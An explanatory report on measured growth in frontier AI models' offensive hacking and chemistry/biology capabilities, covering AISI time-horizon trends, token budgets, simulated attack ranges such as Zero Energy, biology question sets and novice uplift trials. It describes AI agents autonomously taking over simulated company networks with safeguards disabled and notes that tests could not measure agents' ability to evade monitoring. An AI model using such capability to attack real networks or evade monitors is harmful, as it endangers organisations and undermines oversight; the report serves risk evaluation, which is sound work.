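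The new figure does not depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model raises it to at most 5.0 months, still well below eight. Errors in the human completion times could matter more. AISI relied on estimates for most of the tasks and had only a few timings for the six longest. If the estimates were double the true times for the tasks that determine the newest models' horizons, but accurate for the shorter tasks that determine the older models' horizons, one of the roughly 3.4 doublings between late 2024 and February 2026 would come from that error, and the doubling time would be nearer seven months. Nobody has shown that the estimates are wrong in this way, and if they were wrong in the other direction, the doubling time would be shorter than 4.7 months.

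### What independent studies found

The closest independent check comes from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit whose work grew out of a study by one of its founders. That study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks whose tasks would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The 50% horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, doubled about every five months but was still only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

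That horizon was probably too short. Peters based many of the human times on those from Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, but later agreed with a commenter that the Cybench times were hard to compare with others. Peters thought this could be a significant reason for the low result. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) also lists "single-shot" evaluations among the study's limitations and sets out plans for a larger study with Jack Payne.

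Lyptus worked with ten professional security practitioners on the new study, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The study used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to just over three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. That is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every ten months, which is close to the fitted 9.8 months. *Import AI 452*, 4o4 AI's summary of Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, reports that the two newest models were above both of Lyptus's trend lines.

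| Estimate | Tasks | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's hacking tasks | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's hacking tasks | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Peters, July 2025 | Five hacking benchmarks | Over about five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
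| Lyptus, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI's fit to METR's data | METR's software tasks | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

AISI and Lyptus agree that progress has been faster in recent years than over the longer period. Their recent doubling times are only a month apart, but over two years a horizon would grow about 34-fold at AISI's rate and 19-fold at Lyptus's. The different starting dates may explain some of this difference, because if progress was speeding up, a trend that begins in late 2024 should be steeper than one that begins earlier that year.

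Lyptus also used a 50% success rate and a budget of two million tokens, while AISI's 4.7-month figure uses 80% and 2.5 million. AISI keeps its tasks private, which makes them less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Lyptus has released its data, so others can check the fit. Despite these differences, the horizons themselves look compatible. In METR's results, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% ones. If the same ratio holds for hacking, Lyptus's three-hour horizon would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 30 to 50 minutes. AISI measured around 40 minutes for one unnamed recent frontier model.

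Estimates that go back further are less reliable. Peters's first study and the Lyptus study both cover five years or more, but their long-run doubling times differ by a factor of two. Twelve doublings in five years would give the earliest models in Peters's first study horizons of about a tenth of a second, whereas Lyptus put GPT-2 at 30 seconds. It is hard to say what a horizon means for a model that can barely hack, and the long-run trend depends heavily on the answer.

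Studies also disagree about the length of the horizon on a given date. Peters found a horizon of six minutes when AISI was finding one of more than an hour. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a public competition in March 2025, in which four AI agents competed alongside more than 8,000 registered human teams. The agents could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. The best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. This result is much closer to AISI's than to Peters's, although it uses a median competitor rather than a security expert for comparison.

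### The effect of the token cap

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates the 4.7-month trend. This fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, but it restricts newer models more. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a larger budget would have helped them little, while newer ones keep making progress and are more likely to run out of tokens before they finish.

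The problem is worse for time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a person a minute, and millions on tasks that would take an hour. The cap therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, and those tasks distinguish very strong models from fairly strong ones.

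In tests that AISI published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. All ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' paper were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. A single attempt with the larger budget costs around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but the total adds up over dozens of tasks, several attempts at each and many models.

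The token cap also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released in the year before the summer of 2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper has a doubling time three-eighths shorter. If that applied to the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9, but AISI's comparison covers only the more recent models.

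Time horizons rose with the token budget in both AISI's and Lyptus's tests, though less than proportionally. With 20 times as many tokens, AISI's estimate for the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. With five times as many, Lyptus's estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. A trend measured at two million tokens therefore tracks what models can do with a small token budget. Results at larger budgets are more relevant to a government worried about a well-funded attacker.

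### The ceiling of the suite

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in April 2026, were far above both of AISI's trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 45 minutes by April. The trend line was somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, but that difference is small compared with the improvement that followed. Within the 2.5-million-token cap, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of them, and at the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

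Scores this high leave the horizon almost undefined. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of the six long tasks and succeeds in all 30. A model with a true success rate of 95% on such tasks would get a perfect score about one time in five, and one with a rate of 99% would do so about three times in four. The results can't reliably distinguish these success rates, but they imply very different horizons. If each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8, which is roughly typical of METR's results, the 80% horizon would be about six times the length of these tasks at the lower rate and more than 40 times at the higher one. For tasks of about ten hours, those horizons would be about 60 hours and more than 400 hours. Telling them apart would require longer tasks, which the models sometimes fail. In May, AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated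 jump or part of a faster trend.

In May, AISI could not calculate horizons without the cap. A few weeks later, it published its 14-hour estimate at 50 million tokens, using a different method of fitting the curve. The new method penalises extreme values, so it can produce a finite horizon even for a model that hardly ever fails. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May.

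The two-hour estimate at 2.5 million tokens is harder to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on much longer tasks under the same limit. This may be because AISI based the newer estimate on "token-censored" success rates. The term might mean that AISI took attempts with a large budget and counted any unfinished at 2.5 million tokens as failures. If so, some of those attempts might have succeeded under a real limit that pushed the agent to use fewer tokens. The comparison between budgets is more trustworthy than either estimate alone, since AISI used the same method for both.

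AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no newer doubling time for these tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", but its evidence comes from attacks on a simulated network.

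## Can a model carry out a whole network attack?

By November 2026, OpenAI's strongest models were taking control of a simulated company network without human help in every completed run of AISI's hardest hacking test. In 2025, models rarely got past the opening stages of an easier test. Both tests used simulated networks with no security staff trying to stop the agent, so it is much less clear how the models would do against a well-defended organisation.

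### Why separate tasks are not enough

An attack on a company can take dozens of steps, and most of them depend on earlier ones, so even a small chance of failure at each step can make the whole attack likely to fail. An agent that has a 90% chance of completing each step and cannot recover from a failure would finish a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time. It would need about a 98% chance on each step to finish half the time. Real agents can try again, so this calculation underestimates their chances, but it shows why noticing and correcting mistakes matters so much in a long attack.

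Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate the risk, though these failures would make such tests overestimate it.

Irregular's later results suggest that performance on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on long ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of the short challenges at least once, according to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model solved 20 of 22. Yet GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on multi-stage scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

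### What a cyber range adds

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute was moving from puzzles to ranges. Puzzles mostly run on Linux servers, while corporate networks also use Windows and other systems. A puzzle's network is usually a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false trails and no monitoring. Puzzle writers also leave out the slow exploration that a real attack requires, because it would bore people who play for fun. Ghanem thought the important bottlenecks were probably in this exploration.

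In a range, firewalls separate parts of the network, and a document on one machine may contain a clue about another. Testers can record how far the agent got and whether it finished. They can also check whether it did more than find a piece of text, such as changing the behaviour of a simulated industrial controller.

Ghanem pointed out that good ranges are scarce partly because the people who know how to build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges were also unsuitable because their makers had designed them to train people or test much older kinds of AI. In May 2026, AISI had only two ranges, which it considered too few to estimate time horizons.

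### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2025 often reached the first of nine flags on one of the institute's cyber ranges but seldom the second or third. The range was probably The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with 32 attack steps grouped into nine milestones. McFadyen and colleagues describe the agent's goal there as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database.

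AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It covers The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a seven-step range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system (a computer system that runs machinery). The paper estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, but AISI has since put the figure at 20 hours, so both estimates are rough.

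Newer models got further with the same token budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

Models also got further with more tokens, which an attacker can buy without any particular technical skill. As on AISI's separate tasks, progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau observed. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. If the pattern continued, averaging another six would take a billion tokens.

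The number of steps left is a poor guide to how much of the attack remains, because some steps take much longer than others. The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 would take an expert about six of the estimated 14 hours. The remaining ten would take eight hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 report by the NCSC that, in 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. If the NCSC was referring to this run, "more than half" is true only of the number of steps, because the completed steps account for less than half of the estimated time.

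On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got beyond three.

### The first completions

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18, which was still further than Opus 4.6 usually got. If the logarithmic pattern held, Opus 4.6 would have needed about a billion tokens to average 22 steps, while Mythos Preview had a limit of 100 million. Two months of progress in models therefore raised the average about as much as a tenfold increase in tokens would have.

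Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. According to AISI, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

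Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. The 95% confidence interval for a success rate runs from about 7% to 65% after three successes in ten, and from about 26% to 88% after six. These intervals overlap, so the newer Mythos Preview may have been no more reliable on The Last Ones than the older one. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had finished that range.

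Results elsewhere were less consistent. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of ranges, found that they were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in. By October, models were doing much better in an isolated industrial laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

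AISI had already warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

### Zero Energy

AISI left a route through The Last Ones for an agent to find, but its newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether a model can discover and exploit a way through a network that was designed with likely threats in mind and had a security review.

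The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

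AISI published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some press reports contrasted that time with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it.

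The reliability is more impressive than the speed. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%. In April, the best model finished a much easier range in only three of ten attempts. Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so these results don't show which is more reliable, but the newer one needed a little over a third of the time and two-fifths of the money.

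AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference precisely, so the result does not give a new doubling time.

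### How much the test conditions helped

**The starting position** was more favourable to the agents than AISI intended. All of its earlier ranges had begun after the attacker gained initial access, so they did not test breaking in from outside. Zero Energy was supposed to make the agents get past the externally facing machines, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal systems directly. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

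This mistake particularly weakens AISI's claim that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate the models "Critical" for hacking, the top level of the company's risk scale. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The Astra models did the later part of such an attack, but the error let them skip the beginning, so it is unknown whether they could have done that part.

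If all three models had the head start, it can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The lack of safeguards can't explain it either, because AISI disabled them for all three. The comparison is good evidence of a difference in ability, but it may not accurately measure progress over time, because OpenAI sells Sol as a cheaper line than Astra and some of the gap may reflect the type of model. AISI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

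**The safeguards were disabled** in these tests, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the public version has tighter safeguards on riskier hacking help. The company offers a more permissive version to approved security specialists and monitors its use. The results are most relevant to someone who misuses that access, steals the model or defeats its safeguards. They would apply more widely if an open-weight model became as capable.

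The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that many organisations still run. This gave the agents fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the attack easier. However, the agents had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could have improved them.

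**The absence of defenders** is the most serious limitation. The Last Ones had neither defenders nor defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no human or AI investigated or responded to its warnings. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to act.

Some evidence suggests that defenders' responses would matter. The NCSC observed in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and *AgentCyberRange* found that models left warning signals when they faced defences. Both findings predate the Astra models. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from CISA gained initial access to two organisations.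 A water facility quickly isolated them and shut the intrusion down, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. An agent as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might get far into the government organisation's network, whether or not the water facility could stop it.

Because these ranges have no defenders, an agent may also produce more detectable activity than it needs to, so its behaviour there is a poor guide to how stealthy it could be. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. In February 2025, Ghanem said that the first thing to check when assessing the risk from AI hackers was probably their ability to avoid a monitoring system. Zero Energy, which AISI ran 21 months later, could not measure this ability.

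## How fast did models gain expertise in chemistry and biology?

In 2022, frontier models scored well below PhD-level biologists on AISI's written questions. They overtook the biologists in early 2024. By mid-2025, they also outperformed experts at explaining why an experiment had failed and at giving advice based on laboratory photographs. Models have improved since then, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still fell short on harder tests of predicting experimental results.

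Unlike hacking puzzles, most chemistry and biology tests end in written advice, which can be right in several ways, so AISI has other models mark the answers. This makes testing much faster but the scores less certain.

| AISI test | Experts' score | When models overtook experts | Largest lead by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | 60% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | No date given | No figure given |
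| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% |
| Advice from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | No figure given |

The leads are relative to the experts' scores, so the best biology score was about 61%.

### Written questions

AISI began with a broad test of knowledge, reported in May 2024, in which it asked five models more than 600 private questions (AISI, 2024). Its later trend data come from one question set per subject, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge.

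Answers are usually 100 to 400 words long. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI prefers open questions because a model can often get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options. Question writers try to ask what a real user would ask and to avoid anything a simple internet search would answer. They usually test each question on people or models two or three times and revise it before using it.

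The best models' biology score rose by about 15 percentage points between 2022 and early 2024, when it reached the experts' level. It rose by about another 23 points by 2025, so progress did not appear to slow after models caught up with the experts.

The evidence is weaker for chemistry than for biology. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says in a heading that models have "far surpassed" PhD-level expertise in both subjects, but the text below makes that claim only for biology. It describes chemistry as "fast catching up", which could mean that models are catching up with PhD-level chemists or that their chemistry scores are catching up with their biology scores.

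### Laboratory protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Writing one takes planning as well as knowledge, and an expert may need several hours. In AISI's protocol tests, a model gets a high-level goal and must write a full protocol, which is roughly ten times as long as an answer to a short question.

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how AISI scores protocols. Experts list the requirements for each score up to 10, and a protocol must also meet the requirements for every lower score. A protocol that misses one requirement for a low score may therefore get 2 out of 10 even if the rest is excellent. AISI also awards partial credit for each requirement met, to distinguish such a protocol from one that is poor throughout. A score below 5 means that something essential is missing and the experiment would fail. AISI calls protocols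 that score 5 or more "feasible".

According to AISI, models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had some carried out in a laboratory, and they proved workable, but it does not say how many it tried or how it chose them. It now lists protocol writing among the skills at which models outperform PhD-level experts, but does not give the experts' score.

### Troubleshooting and photographs

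Experiments often fail for reasons that the instructions don't cover, so people in laboratories often need help diagnosing failures. AISI's troubleshooting questions describe common problems of this kind. A model first beat expert biologists on them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. The best model scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the biologists in relative terms.

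The troubleshooting questions come from the same two question sets as the general knowledge result, so the two results are not independent. They do show that the models were strongest at troubleshooting. A model that scored 83% on the troubleshooting questions and at most 61% on the whole biology set must have scored below 61% on the rest. The experts also did better on troubleshooting, but by only six percentage points.

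The photograph tests also require models to see what has gone wrong. Each question combines an image with text written as a novice would write it, and AISI runs each task 20 times per model. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' advice was far worse than what a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could have given. Models then beat the experts for the first time, about a year after they had done so on written troubleshooting.

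In late 2025, models still struggled to complete a biological design task from start to finish. With search and other tools, they could find the digital components they needed in public databases, even when the instructions did not name them, but they tended to make mistakes when assembling them. As with attacks on networks, success at the separate steps did not guarantee success at the whole task.

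### Checks from outside government

The best-known outside test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. It was the main project in 2025 of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks (SecureBio, *2025 in Review*). The version in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image.

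Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025 and reported that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, almost twice as high. That is close to the lead of almost 90% that AISI found on its own troubleshooting questions, although different people wrote the two tests and different experts took them.

SecureBio also led *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents doing practical biology work on a computer. Eight models and people with a doctorate or equivalent experience were given three tasks. Software marked the results, so the scores do not depend on a model's judgement. On the two tasks with well-documented methods, people averaged 33% and 20%, while the best models got full marks in all ten runs.

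Models did worst on the task that has no published method. People averaged 22% on it, and every model that answered enough questions to get a score did better than the median person. But three of the eight models refused every question, so the test could not measure their ability. Refusals are making trends in biology harder to measure, because testers without access to a less restricted version of a new model may have no score for it.

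### Results from 2026

AISI had published no newer scores for its own series by the end of October 2026, so the most recent results come from developers. AISI's two posts on chemistry and biology that month were about specialised biological AI tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a troubleshooting test similar to AISI's. PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. OpenAI gave the 156 questions to 12 other experts and compares models with the 80th-percentile expert rather than the average. That expert scored 36.4%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI thinks the test may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it.

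SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the model scored 57.8% on the VCT. This was the highest result SecureBio had seen, 14 percentage points above o3's in 2025. The score leaves out questions that GPT-6 Astra refused, so the comparison slightly overstates its improvement if it would have got those questions wrong. Progress was also uneven, as GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two of SecureBio's other question sets (65.9% against 66.5% on one, and 61.6% against 67.6% on the other).

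GPT-6 Astra did better as an agent. It was the first model to complete a SecureBio design task within the time and computing limits, which suggests that the weakness AISI saw in 2025 was shrinking. When SecureBio asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

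Predicting what will happen in an experiment remains much harder for models than advising on one. OpenAI uses four prediction tests to check whether a model has reached its top level of biological risk. Three of them use unpublished data, so models cannot have memorised the answers. GPT-6 Astra did not meet OpenAI's threshold on any of the four. For each of the three tests where a higher score is better, the table gives the best result from any version of the model that OpenAI tested.

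| Prediction test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before 2026 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Unpublished data, first test | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Unpublished data, second test | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Only one of the three scores rose by much. OpenAI set the provisional thresholds partly by surveying outside experts, so the small improvement between models is firmer evidence than the remaining gap between the scores and the thresholds.

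Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, makes a similar distinction. It concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic does not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it holds this view "with some uncertainty".

Such conclusions rest on judgement as well as scores. In its 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI said it would treat the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry even though it had no definitive evidence. Developers often publish too little evidence for outsiders to check their conclusions. *STREAM* is a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capability, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied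 it to three developers' reports from that spring. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than five of 19 for any test.

### Models as markers

AISI checks its model graders against human experts. When it tests a much stronger model or one from a new family, experts typically mark 50 of its answers on each question set, and AISI compares their marks with the grader's. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

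α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AISI typically gets between 0.75 and 0.90 on its finished question sets, so the graders and experts disagree 10% to 25% as much as they would by chance.

Random errors of this size would largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but a consistent bias would not. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists research showing that model graders tend to favour longer answers, certain styles and models from their own family. If newer models write longer answers, a preference for length would make progress look faster than it was. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) add in *Judge Reliability Harness* that graders can be sensitive to the wording of their instructions, although they sometimes agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other.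 AISI has developed a statistical method that estimates the grader's effect separately from the model's ability.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no sign that AISI's graders favoured their own answers. A bias would also have to amount to 23 percentage points to erase the models' lead on the biology questions, which seems unlikely given such close agreement.

The protocol scores are more doubtful. Pencharz and colleagues published one harmless example, about modifying a garden plant, in which the graders passed 86% of the protocols written by OpenAI's o1-preview and 61% of those by an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then re-marked a small sample of the passing protocols, pooled across models, and lowered more than 70% of the scores. Most often, the grader had not deducted marks for a missing detail that the marking scheme required. Some of the lowered scores may still have been passes,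 but if none were, and the sample was typical of o1-preview, its pass rate would have been about 26% rather than 86%.

The experts' marks may not have been a better guide to success in the laboratory, because the experts applied the scheme strictly and the missing detail may not have mattered. The graders can also err in the other direction by giving a low score to a sound method that the scheme doesn't list. AISI found the discrepancy at about the time it recorded the first feasible protocols, so the late-2024 date is less certain than the results of the laboratory checks that followed.

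### People as a yardstick

Experts' scores depend on how much time and help they have and how hard they try. In the May 2024 tests, AISI's experts could search the web and had up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. They could not consult a colleague or run a quick experiment, which they might do at work.

Pay also affects how people answer. AISI tried giving people a basic fee for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some typed a short wrong answer and moved on. AISI now prefers to work with people it knows, and asks its own staff to look for ways to exploit a payment scheme before using it in a large study.

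Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat $200 per task and set a limit of five hours. Participants spent 175 hours in total, or close to five hours per attempt, so many probably ran out of time. Some also lost marks through programming errors, although the researchers corrected simple slips before scoring. The scores of 20% to 33% may therefore be well below what participants could achieve in an ordinary working week.

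A low expert baseline makes models appear to overtake experts sooner, but it doesn't affect how fast the models' scores rise. If AISI's biologists could have scored 60% with more time and better incentives, the best models of 2025 would only have matched them.

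## Does a model make a novice more capable in the laboratory?

Access to a model clearly helps novices with biology tasks done in writing or on a computer, but there is much less evidence that it helps them carry out experiments. In an eight-week laboratory trial in 2025, 5.2% of novices who could use models finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Newer models also no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back.

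### How testers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model's score on biology questions does not measure uplift. Even if a model answers the test questions correctly, a novice using it may ask the wrong question, miss an error in the reply or contaminate the sample. A high-scoring model also provides no uplift if a patient novice does just as well with a search engine.

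The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Testers give all participants the same task and randomly assign each one to use either a model or only the internet. Participants who chose the model themselves might also be more able or more motivated. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, and the statistical analysis accounts for any that remain by chance.

Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, which is a safe task that needs similar skills. Participants always know whether they have a model, but ideally the assessors judging their work don't, because an assessor's expectations could sway a borderline decision.

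Most early public studies tested written planning or the ability to find information, not laboratory work. Hong and colleagues cite 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI as examples. The few studies of hands-on work, including one by Anthropic in 2025, were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

### AISI's study of written protocols

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means obtaining infectious virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

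Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean that people with a model were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. In this invented example, each group has 100 people:

| Group | Feasible protocol | Not feasible | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model | 54 | 46 | 1.17 |
| Internet alone | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

A 54% success rate gives odds of 1.17, and a 20% success rate gives odds of 0.25, so the odds ratio is about 4.7. The risk ratio, which is 54% divided by 20%, is only 2.7. If 20% of AISI's internet group had succeeded, the confidence interval would mean that between 41% and 66% of people succeed with a model.

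The same odds ratio could mean a rise in the success rate from 2% to about 9%, or from 60% to about 88%. AISI does not give either group's success rate, so its result shows that models helped but not how many novices could write a feasible protocol with one.

AISI also does not give the number of participants. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, a 95% interval as narrow as AISI's would require at least about 260 protocols, so either the study was large or many participants wrote more than one.

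It is also unclear who marked the protocols. When AISI checked its model graders on another protocol task, human experts lowered most of the passing scores they re-marked. If AISI used similar graders here, and they were more lenient towards polished text written by a model, the measured uplift would be larger than the real uplift. Blind marking only partly solves this problem, because assessors can often guess which protocols came from a model.

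### Biology tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of digital tasks, ranging from short questions to longer work with code. Novices who could use several frontier models outperformed a control group without AI on seven of the eight. Expert scores were available for four sets, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three.

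Models working alone often did even better than novices using them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions. On many of the other tasks, then, the novices did not get the models' full performance. On a computer, a user can avoid this by letting the model do the whole task, but in a laboratory a person still has to do the physical work.

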